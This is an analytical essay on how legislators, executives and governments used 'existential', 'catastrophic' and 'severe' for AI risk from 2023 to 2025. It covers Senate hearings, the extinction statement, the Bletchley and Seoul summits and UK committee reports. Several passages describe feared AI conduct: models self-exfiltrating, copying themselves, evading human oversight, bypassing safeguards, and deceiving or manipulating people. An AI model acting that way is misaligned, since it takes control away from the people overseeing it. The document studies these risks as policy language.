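In Kennedy's scenario, people cause human extinction, a case that Bostrom's definition had always covered. Altman accepted the outcome and proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of safety tests, which he linked to Kennedy's assumption. But his example of a test moved the cause from people to the model. It would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of the company's computers. A model that could do so would be dangerous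 even if every developer were sane and well-meaning. Neither Kennedy nor Altman remarked on the difference. In answer to the same question, Montgomery proposed disclosure of training data, and Marcus proposed a review before release, like the one new drugs go through in the United States.

Later Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman which abilities should bring a model under the licensing scheme. Altman asked to send a considered answer afterwards, but when Ossoff insisted, he named the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create "novel biological agents".

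In one morning, Altman had brought loss of control, manipulation and biological misuse into one proposed licensing scheme. Models would be tested for the first before release, and the other two would be grounds for requiring a licence. He did not call any of them existential, and he did not need to, because a regulator can decide that a capability is dangerous without deciding whether the worst result would be thousands of deaths or the end of the species. But he did tell Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that licensing was needed because AGI was approaching, not because of what models could do in 2023.

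Near the end of the hearing, Marcus complained that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think the technology had reached that point. Blumenthal replied that in a sense they had been talking about "bad guys or certain bad actors manipulating AI to do harm". Altman thought it appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but asked them to make time for more capable systems too, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal agreed that the greater danger might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus then told the senators that, sitting beside Altman, he could see how sincere Altman's fears were, though Altman had still not described them in any detail.

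Hawley had been keeping a list of the potential harms, which he read out before the hearing closed:

- loss of jobs
- invasion of privacy
- manipulation of behaviour
- manipulation of opinions
- damage to free elections

Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses, "Did I miss anything?" and went straight on to ask whether to pause AI development for six months. They hardly had time to add extinction to his list, so their silence is weak evidence about what they believed. The list is better evidence of what Hawley had taken from nearly three hours of testimony. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), emphasised election integrity and company liability.

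CNN (2023) quoted Altman's reply to Blumenthal in a passage about employment, including his optimism about "how great the jobs of the future will be". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) quoted his line about his worst fear. Neither passage would have led a reader to the 2015 meaning. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, the hearing was about beating China, and he urged lawmakers not to let ill-considered rules slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

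### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, 25 July 2023

By the time the subcommittee met again in July, Altman and many others had signed a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Three of the signatories appeared before Blumenthal and Hawley: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*).

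In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the dangers by when he expected them. The right-hand column below adds the causes he described, under labels he did not use.

| Period | Amodei's examples | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Now or very soon | Bias, loss of privacy, breach of copyright, factual errors, propaganda | Faulty products and misuse |
| In two to three years | Large-scale destruction, above all through biology; shifts in power between nations | Misuse |
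| Long term | Growing difficulty in controlling autonomous systems; at the extreme, a threat to humanity as a whole | Loss of control, with some misuse |

Amodei's testimony uses the phrase "existential risk" once, in the long-term category. He used it for the worry that a sufficiently powerful AI without proper safeguards "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". He did not say whether he meant only extinction or also a lasting loss that people would survive. His usage covers fewer causes than Bostrom's, because the threat comes from the AI itself. He also mentioned that highly autonomous systems could be misused, but in a separate sentence after he had explained the term.

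Amodei gave far more space to biological weapons, which belonged to the middle category. He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in a textbook and normally takes a great deal of expertise. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI systems could supply that knowledge. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI systems would fill in all of them, unless companies and governments put safeguards in place. Many more people would then be technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

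Amodei described the risk of large-scale biological attacks enabled by AI as a grave threat to U.S. national security. He gave no number of deaths and did not suggest that such an attack could end humanity, so "large-scale" could mean a mass-casualty event or a global catastrophe. The senators had limited means of checking his forecast. He understandably described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more. His claim about AI systems in 2023 rested on the study, but he reached his forecast for 2025 and 2026 by extending a trend.

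Amodei said that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real". He concentrated on biology, even if the long-term danger was worse, because the long-term risks were abstract and distant, and so hard to write policy for. He thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". The White House had argued much the same in 2016.

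Amodei's proposals fit that order. He wanted Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips and trained models from hostile states and thieves, require safety tests before release, and fund better testing methods. He said tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse should have "top priority" because those threats were near and severe. Tests could also measure whether autonomous systems might escape control, as a way of "beginning to get a handle on" future risks. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

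This document shows that in July 2023 the head of Anthropic used "existential risk" to mean an AI that threatens humanity as a whole. He used a different term for the risk from bioweapons, which he treated as a reason to act sooner.

Bengio and Russell put more weight on control. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Bengio called for international rules like those on nuclear technology. He told the senators that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, and that "the shorter timeline is more worrisome". A shorter timeline makes it less useful to separate medium-term from long-term risks, since a long-term danger can become a medium-term one within a few years. Russell said that the way AI works makes it harder to understand and control fully than other powerful technologies.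 That problem would remain even if every user had good intentions, so it concerns misalignment more than misuse.

### From the testimony to the headlines

The timeline was the most widely repeated part of the July hearing. Blumenthal told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter, according to The Washington Times (2023). He used the lower end of Amodei's written estimate, which was two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. He also called the future "not science fiction or fantasy", applying to the biological risks a phrase close to one Amodei had used about the long-term risks.

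Hawley returned to the companies, wanting to protect American workers, families and consumers from firms that "threaten to become a total law unto themselves". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes this passage, and also quotes Amodei telling the senators that large-scale biological attacks were "a grave threat to U.S. national security". These remarks concern the safety of one country and the power of a few businesses, and neither speaker claimed in them that the human species was in danger.

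Some journalists preserved the distinction Amodei had drawn. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) separated the medium-term risk of biological weapons from "longer-term risks to humanity", and reported that he stressed the former because of its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) continued "that could cause human extinction", where "that" could refer to either the AI or the bioweapons risk. Most readers probably thought senators feared an AI-designed plague that would kill everyone. The article itself made the milder claim that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons.

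In this headline, the meaning widened from an AI that threatens humanity to a weapon that AI helps someone make, but an editor seems to have caused the change by compressing two of Amodei's categories into one line. One ambiguous headline doesn't show how the press in general treated the hearing, and Bloomberg's report, published a day earlier, is a counterexample.

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held a closed Senate forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of a series at which invited guests also submitted written statements. Zuckerberg had used the word "doomsday" in 2017 to dismiss Musk's warnings, but here it appeared in an official title alongside the technical term "alignment". The title implies that the subject included machines with the wrong aims, though it could also cover a doomsday that people cause deliberately.

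### Clifford and Donelan in the House of Commons

In London on 8 November 2023, a week after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned two people who were making policy for the government. They were Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the science and technology department. In the committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), no MP asks either man about "existential risk" in those words.

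Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, began by asking for a definition of safety. Clifford replied that it covered two questions: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and how far their actions match what the user intends. These correspond roughly to misuse and misalignment. He said that putting powerful capabilities into the hands of people who "may wish us harm" was a problem for public safety and perhaps for national security. Then he mentioned the "more catastrophic risks" that would follow if society handed more and more of its processes over to AI.

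So far Clifford had seemed to rank the loss of human control above misuse. A few minutes later, describing the declaration that governments had signed at Bletchley, he gave a terrorist building a bioweapon as his example of "catastrophic risks", so he was now using the same adjective for both causes. This was looser than Amodei's testimony, but "catastrophic" does not imply that humanity could never recover, and Clifford did not use the term "existential". He used "safety" more broadly still, answering yes when Clark asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk.

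He said misuse was "really where the security testing is focused". The government wanted to know whether someone could use a model to carry out a large cyberattack or plan a biological attack from beginning to end. He judged the risk from existing models to be relatively low.

Only Mian said "existential risks" that day. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, had asked about organisations that felt left out of the summit. Mian answered that reporters had contrasted civil society groups, which supposedly cared about present-day risks, with companies and technical organisations "more focused on existential risks". He thought the reporters had greatly exaggerated the contrast. Mian was describing other people's language, but "existential" in that contrast means little more than "not yet happening". Bostrom's definition has no such condition and can include a risk that people already face, such as all-out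 nuclear war.

The MPs came closest to the subject when Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford said it did not matter much, since a person killed by a killer robot would not care whether the robot was conscious. He thought conscious machines very unlikely. But he said that some very intelligent people in the field believed AI could match human intelligence in all domains within a decade, and that governments should prepare for the shock. His answer about the robot shows why people can fear rogue AI without believing in conscious machines. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce had suggested in 2016 that such fears depended on a mistaken belief in them.

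Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, gave evidence on 13 December, in a session from the same series, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The committee mainly wanted to know why the government had no plans for an AI bill. Donelan said every country would have to legislate eventually, but that no country yet had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are". In the part of the session on AI, neither she nor the MPs spoke of "existential risk". She talked instead about the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. That term specifies the technology but not how much harm it might do, to whom, or how.

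Chris Clarkson, a Conservative MP, pressed Donelan on whether faked recordings could disrupt the next general election. She said that AI "amplifies an existing risk", since people could already doctor photographs, and later added, "In general, that is what AI does". The MPs continued with the hypothetical example of a video showing a politician kicking a puppy.

Her description works well for forged videos, and also for biological weapons, which states built long before language models existed. It does not fit the machine in Altman's blog post, because no earlier technology had goals of its own that it might pursue against people's wishes. Donelan was answering a question about elections and may not have meant her answer to cover superintelligence. Clifford had used similar words in November, but had conceded that AI might amplify old risks "into a difference of kind as well as magnitude".

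Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, raised a different danger. He said most people the committee met on its trip to the United States had seemed relaxed about AI, but academics at Harvard worried that a few very clever libertarians with "scant regard for democracy" controlled the companies. Donelan rejected that description and pointed out that the companies had volunteered to let governments test their models before release. Stringer did not go this far, but if such people gained permanent power over everyone else, the result could meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk even if the AI obeyed its owners.

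## What did leaders mean by it around the Bletchley Park summit?

On 24 May 2023, eight days after Altman told senators about his worst fears, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Five years earlier, a House of Lords committee had set superintelligent machines aside in favour of more mundane risks.

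The statement doesn't explain its last item, existential threats. They were presumably the worst of the risks, since they end the list, but a reader could not tell whether they came from the technology or from people using it, or whether they threatened humanity or Britain. The item before them is "national security", and politicians discussing that subject had long used "existential threat" to mean a danger to a state. The executives probably meant humanity, because within a week all three had signed a warning about extinction.

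### A sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that warning on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, among the signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not.

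Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended in 2015 that people who meant extinction use the word "extinction". The word specifies how bad the outcome would be, but it excludes the permanent dystopias that Bostrom had also counted as existential risks. The sentence gives no cause, date or probability, so people who feared a superintelligent machine and people who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could both sign it.

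In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, listed malicious use and misinformation among the "immediate AI risks" and said separately that future AI systems "could pose a threat to human existence". Amodei made a similar division in his Senate testimony two months later. But Hendrycks also sent CBS MoneyWatch a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", and Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that it included bioweapons made with AI. "Societal-scale" is much broader than "extinction", since it covers pandemics from which humanity recovers. The list therefore doesn't show that Hendrycks expected such a weapon to kill everyone, though a reader who knew only the one-sentence statement might have assumed so.

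The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared priorities, which is a weaker claim, because two dangers may deserve similar attention even if one is far less likely or far more severe. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a short introduction that explains the statement's purpose by saying that people were discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones.

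Political leaders soon began to quote the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, it follows a reminder not to underestimate the "very real threats" of AI. She then said that AI had both civilian and military uses and was moving faster than its developers had expected. Her "number one priority" was that it should develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", an aim that applies as much to software that assesses loan applications as to a superintelligence. She also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that reports on climate science. The warning about extinction made the subject seem urgent, but these policies did not depend on it.

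### Sunak at the Royal Society

Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October, six days before an international summit on AI safety began at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. He was speaking at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he presented the dangers in this order:

1. AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build.
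2. Terrorist groups could use it to cause fear and destruction on a larger scale.
3. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse.
4. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what is sometimes called superintelligence.

Sunak never used the word "existential", and he mentioned extinction only after describing a loss of control. He said "Indeed" before reading out the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which ties extinction to that loss of control. He had discussed biological weapons earlier, without suggesting that they could end humanity.

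The list is mostly ordered by who or what causes the harm. It isn't ordered by severity, since it runs from weapons of mass destruction down to fraud and then jumps to the worst case of all. Terrorists and criminals cause the harm in the middle of the list, and in the last item the machine itself is the danger. This order matches the distinction between misuse and loss of control more closely than most political speech that year did.

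Sunak also distinguished likelihood from severity. He told people they did not need to lose sleep over the risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", he said, the consequences would be incredibly serious if they came about. Bostrom had reasoned the same way about the first atomic test. Sunak's second reason for acting was that many of the biggest developers of the technology were themselves warning about it.

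LBC's headline lost much of his caution. *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* continues "alongside pandemics and war", replacing the original sentence's "the risk of extinction from AI" with "AI safety". The two phrases have very different meanings. Two weeks later, Clifford told MPs that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk.

### What the summit was for

The government's introduction to the summit, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI. The harm may be deliberate or accidental, may be physical, psychological or economic, and may fall on anyone from one person to the whole world. Officials then narrowed the summit itself to two categories of risk from frontier AI:

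- Misuse, as when a "bad actor" uses new AI capabilities in a biological attack, a cyberattack or an attempt to interfere with critical systems. This could cause "significant harm, including the loss of life".
- Loss of control, which could come from advanced systems whose aims people would try to match to their own "values and intentions".

Neither description contains the word "existential". The description of misuse implies a minimum severity by mentioning deaths, but sets no maximum. The description of loss of control doesn't mention severity. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policies, adding that they did not mean to minimise these issues. Clifford, who helped to prepare the summit, had warned earlier in the year that AI might soon be able to kill "many humans".

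Government scientists did use the term. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), from the Government Office for Science, defines an existential risk in a footnote as one of "human extinction or societal collapse" and says that definitions vary. This definition includes collapses from which civilisation could recover, which Ord's excludes. But it would leave out a stable worldwide tyranny, which Ord's includes, because people would survive and society would go on functioning.

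The paper is inconsistent about causes. Its summary concludes that nobody can rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The matching paragraph in the main text mentions only AI that is "misaligned" or "inadequately controlled". The scientists did not explain why misuse appears in one and not the other, but the rest of their account fits the shorter version better. To pose an existential risk, they wrote, a model would have to gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance and make people's countermeasures ineffective. They gave three ways in which AI might bring about a catastrophic or existential disaster:

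- A system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that many key systems depend on its model, and they fail in unexpected ways. Misuse is one possible reason for the failure.
- People hand over more and more critical systems to AI until they cannot manage without it.

In one of the paper's five scenarios for 2030, intelligence services discover that terrorist groups are trying to develop bioweapons with AI tools. The scientists did not call that danger existential, though they used the word in another scenario, about a system marketed as artificial general intelligence that might be able to get around its own safeguards.

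City AM's *No10* opened with a simpler claim, that AI "if wrongly used" could wipe out the human race. The opening gave wrong use as the only cause and left out societal collapse, though the article later quoted the summary's sentence with all three causes. The article also attributed the conclusion to Number 10, although the paper is marked "Not a statement of government policy". A reader who stopped after the opening could have thought that the government feared extinction through misuse, which Sunak did not suggest in his speech.

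### Harris at the American embassy

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), used "existential" six times, in two quite different ways.

Harris began with AI-enabled cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and AI-formulated bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the "existential threats of AI" because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". Her reason fits the scholarly definition because it refers to the survival of humanity, not just the deaths of millions.

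The examples do not obviously meet the definition. A bioweapon that killed 8 million people would kill one in a thousand of the world's 8 billion. A bioweapon could qualify if it were severe enough, as Bostrom had allowed. It is much harder to see how a cyberattack could end humanity, unless it led to something else, such as a nuclear war. "Millions" may have been a loose way of saying "a great many", but a listener would have concluded that experts considered an attack on that scale an existential threat.

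Harris's list does not include misaligned AI. In both of her examples, people use AI to attack other people. Sunak had associated extinction with a machine beyond human control six days earlier, and Amodei had used "existential risk" for such a machine in his written testimony in July. Harris was describing how others talked, and she may have meant "from cyberattacks to bioweapons" as a sample, so the omission doesn't prove that she rejected the fear of losing control. But she did not describe that fear anywhere else in the speech.

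Harris then turned to current harms that, "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples and asked of each whether it was not existential for the person or thing affected. The table compares all six of her examples with Bostrom's 2002 grid of scope and intensity, in which "terminal" means death or irreversible ruin.

| Harris's example | Who or what is in danger | Place in Bostrom's grid |
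|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks of unprecedented size | Humanity | Global, but probably endurable |
| AI-formulated bioweapons | Humanity | Global, and terminal only if humanity cannot recover |
| A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan | The patient | Personal, and terminal if he dies without treatment |
| An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit faked photographs | The woman | Personal, and not terminal in itself |
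| Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison | His family | Personal, and terminal for the father if he never gets out |
| A flood of disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction | Democracy | None, because the grid is about people |

The patient and the prisoner are closer to Bostrom's idea than they first appear, since he counted a fatal accident and a lifetime in prison as terminal for one person. But he required both wide scope and high intensity for a risk to be existential. Harris kept some of the intensity in these two cases and reduced the scope to one person or household, while in the cyberattack example she kept the scope and lowered the intensity. Her example of democracy is closer to the language of security debates, in which the thing under threat need not be humanity.

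Harris was arguing about priorities. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions, whereas the British hosts had sent many of those harms to other forums. She didn't need the word "existential" to make this argument, because a patient who loses his healthcare has a strong claim to a government's help whatever anyone calls his situation. Using it let her claim for present harms some of the urgency that the extinction statement had given to future ones. But if "existential" applies to whatever would ruin somebody's life, governments can no longer use it to distinguish the dangers humanity could not recover from.

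The faulty healthcare algorithm in Harris's example is not a case of misuse, because nobody meant to hurt the patient. The summit's main discussion paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, says that discrimination caused by a biased model can be seen as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. By that standard, Harris did mention misaligned AI, but only in its mildest form and among the harms to individuals.

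British officials had said beforehand that they did not see the speech as overshadowing the summit, according to LBC.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On the day Harris spoke, the 28 countries at the summit and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". Its strongest passage is about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

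The declaration's phrase "deliberate or unintentional" repeats a distinction from a few lines earlier, where the governments wrote that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration therefore covers both of the summit's categories, and the governments allowed that either could be catastrophic. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation, which AI might amplify. They did not say how many people a catastrophe would have to harm, or whether humanity would recover, so "catastrophic" could describe either a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals or the end of the species.

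This broad wording probably helped the signatories, which included the United States and China, to agree, because a government that thought extinction far-fetched could still accept that AI might do catastrophic harm. The agreement did not need a more exact word, since the countries mainly promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances.

Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The corresponding passage in the Bletchley Declaration does not include the words "to humanity", and adding them brings a phrase of uncertain scope close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

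### Eight roundtables and two meanings

On the same day, participants at the summit met in eight roundtables, and the UK Government published a summary of each in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The word "existential" appears under two headings in these summaries, with a different meaning under each.

The roundtable on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, discussed cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, almost exactly the dangers Harris had called existential. Participants thought the best models of the day made such attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, and expected the danger to grow. They called the risks to the public "significant", but the summary doesn't describe those risks as existential.

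The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, led by Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, states that "Current models do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. The next sentence repeats the one from the Government Office for Science almost word for word, including "misused" among the causes, so the inconsistency in that paper's summary also appears in the record of the summit. Participants also suggested that governments might restrict, or even pause, some parts of frontier AI development while work on safety continued.

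Marietje Schaake of Stanford University led the discussion of AI's effects on society. According to its summary, "known frontier AI" posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This seems to contradict the notes from the other discussion, in which existing models presented no existential risk. The two are consistent only if the other notes are about humanity and this summary is about institutions and rights.

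In the corresponding passage, the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the final account of the summit, replaces "existential" with "urgent" and adds "may". It mentions suggestions that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". "Urgent" describes the participants' point better, because they were arguing that these harms needed attention now.

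Sunak closed the summit on 2 November. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the risks in a new order, with bias and misinformation first, then misuse, and finally "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". He did not mention extinction this time. He quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI was likely to be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", which is gentler than Hawking's warning to the BBC about the end of the human race.

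### Objections at the time

Some critics thought that leaders were paying too much attention to remote dangers, and the government's own papers recorded this view. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* notes that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely and that some believed the subject distracted people from present harms. It also notes that many others feared loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic". The Government Office for Science added that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

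Hendrycks had answered this objection in May, when he said that the industry and governments should face the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks. The chair's summary of the summit likewise states that addressing frontier risks and addressing existing harms are not "mutually exclusive". A government can do both, but this answer doesn't show how it should divide limited money and attention between them.

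Peta Masters of King's College London wrote in the university's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the leading developers had an interest in overclaiming and in mystifying non-specialists. Sunak had treated the developers' warnings as a reason to take the danger seriously, but Masters saw their business interests as a reason for caution. The Government Office for Science partly agreed with her, noting that companies need people to believe their models are powerful in order to attract investment. The objection is weaker against signatories such as Bengio and Russell, who worked at universities, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a particular claim is false.

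Other critics objected to the summit's scope. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds told the Science Media Centre that the term "frontier AI" left out systems built for specific tasks, which were much more common. Two of Harris's examples, the healthcare algorithm and the facial recognition, could well be such systems. The officials who planned the summit had partly anticipated this objection by including narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but a program that wrongly cancels insurance would hardly have qualified.

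An expert quoted by the University of Oxford thought that "hype is harmful" and that killer robots were not the greatest worry. In the expert's view, disinformation, biased public services, cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons differed in severity and urgency, and each needed its own solution. This is an argument against any single label for AI's dangers, whether "existential" or "catastrophic". The expert still called Bletchley "a good start".

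A panellist at Chatham House, a London policy institute, saw the risks as more closely related, with many of them arising because nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as intended. That problem plainly includes a machine that escapes control. It includes a chatbot that helps a terrorist with a weapon only because the panellist defined "intended" to cover society's laws and values as well as the user's wishes. A system that reliably respected those laws would refuse to help.

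People who worried most about extinction had the opposite complaint. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the event overall but regretted that the declaration had "neglected existential risk" and that officials had softened the language on the most important issues. The post also found Sunak's words weaker than before, which fits the difference between his two speeches. A commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, on an effective altruism forum, noticed that the text "stops short" of mentioning an AI takeover or the death of every human, but thought the wording slightly better than expected and gave it "maybe B+". The declaration did mention loss of control, which these writers feared could lead to those outcomes.

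### Seoul and afterwards

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments changed the adjective again, this time to "severe". The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts they agreed, none of which contains the word "existential" or "catastrophic". The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement that refers to "severe risks". China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, signed neither.

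The ministers gave two examples of what might make a risk severe. One was a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by bypassing its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

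This wording covers misuse and loss of control with one term, as the Bletchley Declaration had, but it describes what the model can do instead of how many people would suffer. Testers can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon or copies itself to another computer, but not whether the result would be thousands of deaths or extinction. The ministers still had to decide how much ability was too much, and they planned to develop proposals for such thresholds before the next summit, in France. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

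Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, made parallel promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government, each would publish a framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them enough. In the most extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The governments left the companies to set these thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. "Intolerable" is a judgement about what to accept, so a company could apply it to a weapon that might kill thousands of people as well as to a machine that might kill everyone.

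The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but later summits dropped "safety" from their titles. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the summit's main statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet. India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. A title is weak evidence of what people discussed, but governments that wanted to draw attention to extinction would probably have chosen different titles.

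Fear of losing control of AI remained part of official speech in Britain. The House of Lords Library quotes Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who used his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 to speak of possible risks from autonomous, "non-human" systems that might escape human oversight. This was the last danger on Sunak's 2023 list, and McCallum made clear that it would come from the machine.

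## How did parliamentary and commissioned reports define it?

Few committees or consultants defined "existential risk" exactly, though they had more room to do so than ministers giving speeches. Two British parliamentary committees reported on AI within six months of each other. One discussed existential risk mainly as a national security problem, while the other used the term for a loss of human control and distinguished it from lesser catastrophes.

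### The Commons committee's "existential challenge"

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report published on 31 August 2023, lists twelve challenges for governments. Most are familiar problems such as bias, privacy and copyright. The twelfth is "the Existential challenge". The committee wrote that some people consider AI a major threat to human life and that, if this is possible, "governance needs to provide protections for national security".

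A major threat to human life could mean a great many deaths or the end of the species. The proposed answer suggests a great many deaths, because national security usually means protecting one country from hostile states and groups.

The committee's evidence mixes the destruction of humanity with the killing of many people. It begins with Ian Hogarth, an investor and chair of the government's AI taskforce, who had written that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The committee then reported that Matt Clifford, another government adviser, expected "such a prospect" to be realistic soon. As support, it quoted his remark that the models of two years' time could "kill many humans, not all humans", which explicitly excludes the outcome Hogarth had described.

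Clifford had been more careful than the committee's summary suggests. He spoke to TalkTV on 5 June 2023, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he first separated the near-term risks, which were new recipes for bioweapons and large cyberattacks, from the long-term ones. He used "existential risk" for what might follow the creation of "a new species, an intelligence that is greater than humans", and thought two years was an optimistic estimate for machines to overtake people. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said the chance was "not zero".

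Clifford then returned to bioweapons and cyberattacks, the threats he thought could kill many people within two years. The committee presented this forecast of a mass-casualty event as a forecast about the destruction of humanity. Its footnote cites a story in The Times with "could kill many humans" in the headline. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* noted that Clifford had already objected to such headlines, saying that they did not reflect his views.

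The committee next turned to a submission by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange of the University of Cambridge. They had described ways in which AI could threaten national or international security:

- It could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons.
- It could cause a conflict to escalate when nobody intended it to.
- It could undermine nuclear deterrence.

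An engineered plague or an all-out nuclear war might be existential in Bostrom's sense, but a chemical attack on a city would not be. The committee did not say how bad any of these events would have to be to count under its heading. It also quoted an argument for acquiring AI that had little to do with human survival. Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, called AI "the future of defence capability" and wanted Britain at the forefront.

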